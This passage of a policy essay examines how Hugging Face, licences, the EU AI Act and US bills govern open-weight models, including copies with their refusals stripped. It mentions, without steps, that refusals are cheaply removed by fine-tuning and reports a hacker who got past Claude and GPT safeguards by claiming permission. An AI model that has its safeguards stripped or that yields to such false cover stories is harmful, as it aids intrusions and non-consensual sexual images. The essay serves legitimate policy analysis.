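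AI Forensics also set up its own Spaces to see what people would ask for. In *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the group reports that 73% of the requests it monitored were sexual. Of those, 83%, or about 61% of all requests, were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. The targets were nearly always women, and some were children. Visitors to a few image-editing tools aren't typical of the hub's users, so these percentages don't describe Hugging Face as a whole. But only 3% of the Spaces that AI Forensics audited showed any sign of moderation. Hugging Face could put a filter in front of a Space, or shut it down and end access immediately. The usual excuse for inaction, that nobody can control weights once they are public, therefore doesn't apply to Spaces.

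People who find themselves depicted also need a practical way to complain. Reporting a repository on Hugging Face opens a public discussion, according to the company's *Moderation* page. That suits a report of a broken file, but a woman reporting a tool for making nude images of her would have to draw attention to it, under an account name, on a page anyone can read. Two days after AI Forensics published its findings, Hassan (2026), the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive to ask, among other things, how someone can notify the company about sexual images made with the tools it hosts. She asked for answers by 20 August.

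### Access conditions, tags and rankings

A model's uploader can require people to request access before downloading it, which is known as gating. Hugging Face approves these requests automatically by default once users share some personal information, according to its *Gated models* page. The uploader can instead review requests by hand. They can also withdraw a user's access at any time, which prevents further downloads but doesn't affect any copy the user already has.

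Gating can still be useful after a download because it leaves the uploader with a list of recipients. If a hospital discovered that its gated summarising adapter invented treatments, it could warn everyone on the list. Without gating, it could only post a notice and hope that people saw it.

Gating limits misuse only as much as the person controlling access enforces it. The GLM-5.3 version that stayed online after the October removal is gated, so users must accept conditions before getting access, but the person who removed the model's refusals also decides whom to let in.

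Strict gates fail when other people publish ungated copies, as they do with Meta's Llama models. In *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user complains of a long wait for Meta's permission to download some of these models. Another user explains that the request needs manual approval and recommends looking for an ungated copy, such as those from Unsloth. Neither user seems to have had a harmful purpose, but anyone Meta had turned down could have downloaded the same copies.

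Hugging Face also has a "Not For All Audiences" tag, which puts a warning in front of a model's page that visitors can click through. A program that downloads the model by name never opens the page, so its user may not see the warning. Few of the relevant models have the tag. Lin and colleagues found it on 16.5% of the language models without refusals, and Wang and colleagues found it on 11.7% of the Hugging Face repositories that stored the harmful image models they traced. Uploaders can add the tag themselves, so these percentages probably overstate the share of models that Hugging Face's staff had reviewed.

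Hugging Face also says it can respond to flagged content by lowering a model's visibility in the trending list and in users' feeds, or by asking the uploader to make the model private or gate it. A tiny fraction of models receives nearly all downloads, so lowering a model's visibility probably reduces casual use. It has less effect on people who know what they want. One of the large repackaging accounts in 10a Labs' study takes requests, and users had opened about 3,000 discussions there.

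### Licences and staged releases

A licence is the only control in the table that still applies to a model after it has been downloaded. If its terms prohibit using the model for fraud, that prohibition still covers someone who downloaded it a year ago. Longpre and colleagues found that models with unrestricted licences account for a shrinking share of downloads, and that models whose licences include acceptable-use rules have mostly replaced them. But Laufer and colleagues found that people who adapt models often drop the restrictive licence label. Developers also can't enforce the terms unless they learn that someone has broken them, which is unlikely when the model runs on a private computer.

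Licences are easier to enforce on the hub, where breaches are public. A rights holder can send Hugging Face a takedown notice. If the uploader contests it, the claimant has 14 US business days to take legal action, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Hugging Face can also remove models for breaching another party's terms. It once took down models that imitated the singing voice of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. In one case, a co-founder explained that making a model for "political purposes" breached the terms of the underlying software, and added that Hugging Face prohibited impersonation without consent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that similar models of Joe Biden's voice stayed up.

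Staged release gives a developer the most control, but only until the last stage, when the public can download the model. Before then, selected people test it, and if they find a serious problem, the developer can still retrain it or keep the weights private. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages and lost this control when it published the weights.

Sharing weights with even a limited group can end a staged release early. Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted the weights publicly about a week later. A developer can avoid this risk by giving testers access through its own service, because they never receive the weights. After a release goes wrong, the developer's best remaining option is to handle the next model differently.

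### The dispute over removing unrestricted models

People who want hubs to remove more models mostly accept that this wouldn't stop a skilled criminal. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he distinguished this from offering the modified models to everyone. An experienced team could remove the refusals cheaply even from GLM-5.3, but anyone else who can download the modified model needs neither the money nor the expertise.

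10a Labs' study of software on GitHub also suggests that convenience affects which models people use. It found 1,643 applications that use or recommend a language model without refusals, and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. About 43% of the applications mentioned Ollama, which can fetch and start a model with one command, while 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. The number of new applications began to climb when Ollama's service matured, months before the surge in altered models. 10a Labs concludes that removing originals barely affects availability, but it doesn't measure the effect on use. If people choose whatever is easiest to install, as its figures suggest, making a model harder to install should reduce use, even if a determined person can still find a copy.

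Opponents of removal point to legitimate users. The developer of the removal tool says most of the demand comes from research, and Woodward agrees that unrestricted models help security professionals investigate flaws, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the Transformer article. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the demand is for research, but some researchers do use these models. For example, Waibl and colleagues used models without refusals to write the test prompts for their comparison of filters.

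Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in shows that defenders need models that will handle attack code, but it is weaker evidence that they need altered models. CAISI found that the ordinary GLM-5.2 refused none of the exploit-writing tasks it was given, so some defenders may need only an unaltered open-weight model.

The other objection is that removed models just move to sites with fewer rules. Some have done so since 2025, but models banned from Civitai also went to Hugging Face, a mainstream site whose own policy prohibited many of them. If Hugging Face had enforced that policy faster, those models would have had a smaller audience.

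Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the risks of these models outweigh the benefits, partly because nobody can control a model after its release. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how refusals work inside a model, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". He would like researchers to look for ways to customise models without removing nearly every restriction.

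A hub could likewise base its rules on how capable a model is. An altered model with half a billion parameters can do little damage, and a student may learn a lot from it, while an altered GLM-5.3 can write working exploits. Hugging Face could require identity checks for access to the altered GLM-5.3 without restricting the smaller model. This would inconvenience some researchers, and it would work only if the company also looked for ungated copies. The case for removing models that their makers advertise for attacks is stronger still, since researchers have little need for the advertising and the company's policy already prohibits such models.

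### Nvidia's purchase of the hub

Whoever owns Hugging Face decides how the company uses its controls over released models, and the owner is about to change. On 3 September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. The price is about 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue and nearly twice what Nvidia paid in its largest previous acquisition, according to *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026).

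In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive promised that Hugging Face would continue to support open models from every developer, and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's hardware to build or deploy through it. The promise matters because Hugging Face works with chips and cloud services that compete with Nvidia's, and Stanciuc considers this neutrality a large part of its appeal. Nvidia has also published more than 500 models on the hub. A small change to the search ranking could favour those models over a rival's, and outsiders would find it hard to detect.

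Huang's announcement mentions improving safety but contains no commitments on moderation. Nvidia has reasons both for and against stricter moderation. It sells the chips people use to fine-tune and run open models, so it profits from wide distribution whether or not a model still refuses anything. But it also has far more money than Hugging Face to spend on reviewing uploads, and more to lose from a scandal. Any policy change could take effect quickly, because users who keep using the site for ten days after Hugging Face posts a new policy are taken to have accepted it. The purchase also covers Transformers, PEFT and TRL, which Hugging Face maintains, so one company would own the main place where people get models and several of the main tools they use to adapt them.

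The US Justice Department is looking at how Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face would affect competition. According to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, officials have asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals. The department, which was already investigating how Nvidia sells chips and invests in other companies, declined to comment. The deal had not closed when Reuters reported the inquiry on 28 October, and Nvidia expected to complete it in the first half of 2027.

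## Legal duties for people who modify models, and the dispute over open weights

Hugging Face's rules bind only people who use its site. Laws can also cover people who share models elsewhere, and can impose fines. But the main AI laws in the EU and the United States place nearly all their duties on companies that train large models. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model usually has none of those duties, even if the fine-tuning removes the model's safeguards.

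### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act regulates the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that develops it and makes it available in the EU. The Act doesn't specify when someone who fine-tunes the model becomes the provider of the new version. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a modifier as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the large-scale risk that the Act associates with the most advanced models). The Commission's "indicative criterion" is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training.

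The guidelines estimate compute with the same formula that gave the cost of the hospital's training run, six operations per parameter per token. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. The hospital's run on ten million tokens took 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, 500,000 times fewer. To reach the threshold, the hospital would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, which would cost roughly $420,000 to $510,000 instead of about a dollar. Even the project that taught Llama 2 to write Icelandic used only about 1% as many tokens as Meta's original training.

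Some developers don't publish enough information for a modifier to work out the original compute. The guidelines then substitute a fixed threshold:

| What the modifier knows | Threshold for becoming a provider |
|---|---|
| The original compute, or enough to estimate it | A third of the original compute |
| Neither, and the model has no systemic risk | A third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² operations |
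| Neither, and the model has systemic risk | A third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations |

The fixed numbers come from two other thresholds. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Under the Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. For Llama 3, the fixed threshold would be about a seventh of the real one, but the hospital would still need almost 70,000 times as much compute to reach it.

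A modifier who crosses the threshold must document the changes for regulators and companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the new training data. These duties cover only the modification. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission, test the modified model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications would meet the threshold and described it as mainly forward-looking.

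These rules can apply even if a model is never uploaded to the hub. The guidelines treat a model as on the market if an organisation uses it internally for something essential to a service it provides to others. A hospital's patient care could qualify. A company can also become a model's provider without training the model. This happens if the developer clearly excludes the EU when supplying the model elsewhere, and the company then builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU.

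When a customer fine-tunes a model through a hosted service, the guidelines don't settle whether the customer or the service is the modifier, but they suggest that control of the weights may be an important factor. For a model on a hub, the provider is the person or company that developed and uploaded it, not the company that runs the hub.

### The open-source exemption and the 2026 changes

Open-source developers have fewer duties. They don't have to write the technical documentation or, if they are outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, because publishing weights reveals little about either. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

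To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use, and let anyone use, change and redistribute the model for free. A licence that requires extra permission above a certain number of users fails this test, which rules out Meta's Llama licences. Developers can still prohibit uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights, and can verify users' identities for security. Under the guidelines, collecting personal data for other purposes counts as payment, so a company that makes people request access to its model and then uses the list of recipients for marketing could lose the exemption.

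The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to recall a model from the market. For an open-weight model, a recall could remove the official download but not the copies people already have.

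The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the EU postponed rules for high-risk systems, including AI safety components in regulated products, which now apply from August 2028. For a hospital that uses its model in a medical device, those rules may be more demanding than the rules on models. None of the changes Mayer Brown describes alters the one-third test. The Commission's guidelines are dated 18 July 2025, although the firm gives 2026 dates for them.

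The Omnibus also bans AI systems for making sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or any sexual images of children. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban covers systems marketed for this purpose, systems without reasonable measures to prevent such images, and people who use a system to make them. It has no compute threshold, so it could apply to the person behind a small web application that makes people in photographs appear naked. It is less clear whether an adapter file counts as a system before anyone combines it with a base model.

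### What a compute test misses

Removing safeguards takes very little compute. Anthropic spent about 2,200 GPU-hours removing GLM-5.3's refusals. If it used H100s at their full theoretical speed, the job took fewer than 8 × 10²¹ operations, less than a quarter of even the lower fixed threshold. If GLM-5.3 counts as a model with systemic risk, the job was more than 400 times too small to reach the threshold that would apply. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a run no larger than the hospital's can remove refusals.

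The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats the one-third figure almost as a fixed boundary. It says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A person who removed GLM-5.3's refusals could reasonably conclude that the model rules didn't apply. The Commission could still argue that the figure is only an indication and that removing them significantly affects systemic risk.

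The counting method also leaves out some sources of capability. In distillation, a developer doesn't have to count the compute used to train the teacher model. For s1, that would have excluded all the compute Google used to train Gemini.

The rule still leaves some responsibility with the original developer. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the systemic risk. That implies the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones. If so, a developer releasing an open-weight model with systemic risk ought to assess what happens when someone cheaply removes its refusals, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

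Regulators still have good reasons to exempt small modifiers. They couldn't read documentation for even a small share of the millions of models on the hub. Paperwork that took a lawyer just one hour would cost the hospital many times more than the computing. Someone planning a crime would ignore the requirement, so the burden would fall mainly on people with lawful projects.

A rule against weakening safeguards would target the danger more directly, but it could also apply to the hospital. Qi, Panda and colleagues weakened a Llama model's refusals just by training it to summarise conversations. A regulator who measured only refusals could wrongly conclude that someone had tried to remove them deliberately. A rule based on the modifier's purpose would avoid this mistake, and the EU's ban on sexual images works partly that way. But such rules have the same weakness as Hugging Face's policy,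 because people can describe a harmful model in neutral terms.

Regulators could instead apply stricter rules only to derivatives of models that have shown dangerous capabilities. An altered copy of GLM-5.3 would then need a safety test, while the hospital's summariser would not. Someone would have to test the base models and keep an up-to-date list of those with dangerous capabilities.

### American law and the bills before Congress

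The United States has no general federal law on frontier AI, the most capable models at any given time. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted their own laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. California's law applies to developers who use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Fine-tuning counts toward that total, so someone who modifies a model could in principle be covered, but only if they used that much compute themselves. The hospital's run used about 200 million times less compute than the threshold.

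The threshold may also miss some of the open-weight models that worry regulators most. GLM-5 uses about 40 billion parameters for each token, so by the six-operations formula its developer would have to train the model on roughly 417 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, almost 28 times as many tokens as Meta used for Llama 3. This estimate leaves out compute used for reinforcement learning, but a model of this design can probably become very good at hacking while staying below California's threshold.

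Members of Congress have proposed three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online essay about the bill, it covered developers above 10²⁶ operations and set duties based on their revenue and spending. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, presented it as a risk-based framework aimed at large developers. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte hasn't formally backed the new version. It is the least prescriptive of the three bills and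 sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would formalise what the Trump administration already does. Both the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act rely on independent organisations to check models.

The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November, and Targeted News Service carried their announcement of the draft text on 2 December. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the bill's targets as "frontier labs". Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.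 Emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | First developer | Modifier | Hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, model rules | In force, with fines since August | Yes | Above a third of the original compute | No, the uploader is responsible |
| California's law | In force | Above 10²⁶ operations | Only with more than 10²⁶ operations of their own | No |
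| FRONTIER Act | Proposed, revised since July | Yes | Only very large ones in the July version | No duty described |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced | Yes, with approval before release | No duty described | No duty described |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes, with government testing | No duty described | No duty described |

"No duty described" in the table means that the sponsors' announcements and Hashim and colleagues' comparison discuss only the companies that build frontier models. The bills' detailed definitions could still cover people who modify those models. For instance, a bill that defined a developer as anyone who trains a version of a frontier model could cover a student who trains an adapter.

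Requiring approval before release suits open-weight models better than emergency powers do. A regulator can make OpenAI switch off a model that runs on OpenAI's servers, but an order to Z.ai after publication would affect only Z.ai's own service and download page. Under the SAFE AI Act's liability rule, if a third party fine-tunes an open model and the model then attacks someone, a court would also have to decide whether the action was unintended and whose model it was.

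The state laws define a catastrophic risk as one where the deaths, injuries or damage come from a single incident, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The federal draft that led to the FRONTIER Act had no such condition. A law without that condition could count the combined harm from thousands of small attacks by people who had downloaded the same model.

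The current Congress ends in early January 2027. Any of these bills that hasn't passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Pressure on Chinese open-weight models

The American government has also considered acting against Chinese developers directly. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a White House official accused Moonshot of secretly training on the outputs of American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Bessent also mentioned the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to the firms on it. A listing could make it harder for Moonshot to obtain chips, but it wouldn't by itself stop Americans from running models they had already downloaded.

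China was reportedly considering export controls on new open-weight models at the same time. Until then, its government had promoted AI as a global public good, and its companies had commercial reasons to publish. A product director at Z.ai said in 2025 that the company had to be open for people to use its models. Uren expects the government to become less comfortable with open releases as the models grow more dangerous and their safeguards remain easy to remove. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights about a month after these reports, so if China has adopted controls, they didn't prevent that release.

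### The open letter and the case against release

Talk in Washington of restrictions prompted a public defence of open models. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, began with 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike. Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270 companies and organisations by 3 August. OpenAI, Google and Unsloth had joined by then, but Anthropic was not listed.

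The letter argues that open weights let hospitals, factories and small companies adapt AI without depending on one supplier, and that this competition lowers prices. Its main security claims are that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that a few closed models would create single points of failure, because someone can steal or misuse a closed model in ways that outsiders can't detect. The letter asks the government to give researchers more computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions".

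Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to counter any government plan to ban or limit open models. Many signatories, including Nvidia, Hugging Face and Unsloth, would lose money under such a ban. Fortune (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, asks whether the support is genuine. OpenAI's and Google's signatures are better evidence of genuine support in one respect, because both companies earn money from closed models. But they also publish open ones, and signing didn't commit them to releasing anything.

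The letter's claim about research is well supported. Most of the studies of refusals and emergent misalignment used open-weight models, because researchers needed to retrain the models or look inside them. The letter's comparison with open-source software is weaker. When volunteers find a flaw in a program, the maintainers can publish a fix that most users install. Releasing a new version of a model doesn't fix the old one, and an attacker who prefers the old version can keep using it.

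The signatories concede in their letter that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They conclude that governments should respond without prohibiting open weights, but they don't say what evidence would make a restriction timely.

People who favour restrictions start from the same fact. A developer that keeps its weights private can publish them next month, but a developer that publishes them today can't change its mind. The UK AI Security Institute's doubts about safeguards for public weights and Catherine Flick's objection to unrestricted models both rest on this loss of control. This argument is strongest when nobody yet knows how dangerous a model is. Suppose waiting m months costs the public a benefit B per month, and there is a probability p that early release would cause harm H that the delay could prevent.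 Waiting is then worthwhile if

pH > mB

For a small summarising model, p and H are tiny and a delay would achieve nothing. For a model that can write working exploits, even a modest p could justify months of testing, provided the delay is useful. It helps if the developer learns something from testing or software makers repair flaws in the meantime, but much less if another company publishes an equally capable model the following week.

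Because of that last possibility, some people who take the danger seriously still reject restrictions. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calls keeping dangerous models away from criminals "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on securing computer systems. A month later he argued that an outright American ban on foreign open models made no sense, partly because American companies use them for defence. Better security would help under any law on open weights, but replacing old hospital software takes time, and delaying a model's release by even a few months could provide some of it.

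### What an open model adds for an attacker

The dispute depends heavily on marginal risk, the harm an open model adds to what attackers could already do with closed models, earlier open models or no AI at all. If n people attempt an attack and a share p of them succeed, the number of extra successful attacks is

n₁p₁ − n₀p₀

where the subscript 1 refers to a world with the new model and 0 to a world without it. Suppose 1,000 people use closed models to break into companies and 20% succeed, which makes 200 successful attacks. A new open model raises the success rate to 25%. It also attracts 500 more attackers, who like the low price and the absence of a provider that could close their accounts. There are now 375 successful attacks, so the model has added 175. Blaming it for all 375 would more than double its effect. Looking only at the higher success rate among the original 1,000 people would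 give 50 extra attacks and miss most of the increase.

One case suggests that the increase can be small. Uren reports that researchers at OALABS obtained the working files of a hacker with little skill who had used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker claimed to have permission for the work, so in more than 1,000 sessions GPT-5.2 flagged only one violation of its rules and Opus only nine. Uren thinks the hacker could have automated the attacks just as much with Qwen 3.6 on his own computer. If so, an open model would have given him privacy and lower costs but little new ability.

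This is a single case, and investigators are more likely to find careless hackers than careful ones. The hacker used closed models from late 2025, and some companies have since tightened their safeguards. In Anthropic's tests, Claude refused requests with a false cover story that often worked on GLM-5.3. As closed models become harder to misuse, an open model with the same skills adds more to what an attacker can do. This weakens the argument that open models are harmless because closed ones already help criminals.

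The added risk also depends on which other open models are available. An American company that publishes a model weaker than GLM-5.3 gives attackers little they can't already download, so banning its release would do little for security. The company that publishes the most capable open model adds the most risk. Regulators could therefore concentrate on releases that would be much more capable than existing open models. They would still need an absolute limit because, as Wallace and colleagues warned, many small advances can add up to a dangerous one.

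The same test applies to the benefits. Hugging Face investigated the July attack with a model that was already public, so another open model of similar ability would have added little to its defence. The letter's argument that defenders need comparable models justifies keeping capable models available to them, but doesn't show that every new release improves security.

Ranking modifiers by the marginal risk they add gives nearly the opposite order to ranking them by compute. A company might spend half a million dollars teaching an 8-billion-parameter model several languages and cross the EU's threshold while adding almost nothing to what criminals can do. Someone else can train an adapter in a few minutes that makes sexual images of a private individual. For hacking, the risk added by an altered copy of GLM-5.3 falls between these two cases. Even the unaltered GLM-5.2 accepted exploit-writing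 tasks that didn't mention harm, so removing refusals adds most for people who openly ask for help with a crime.
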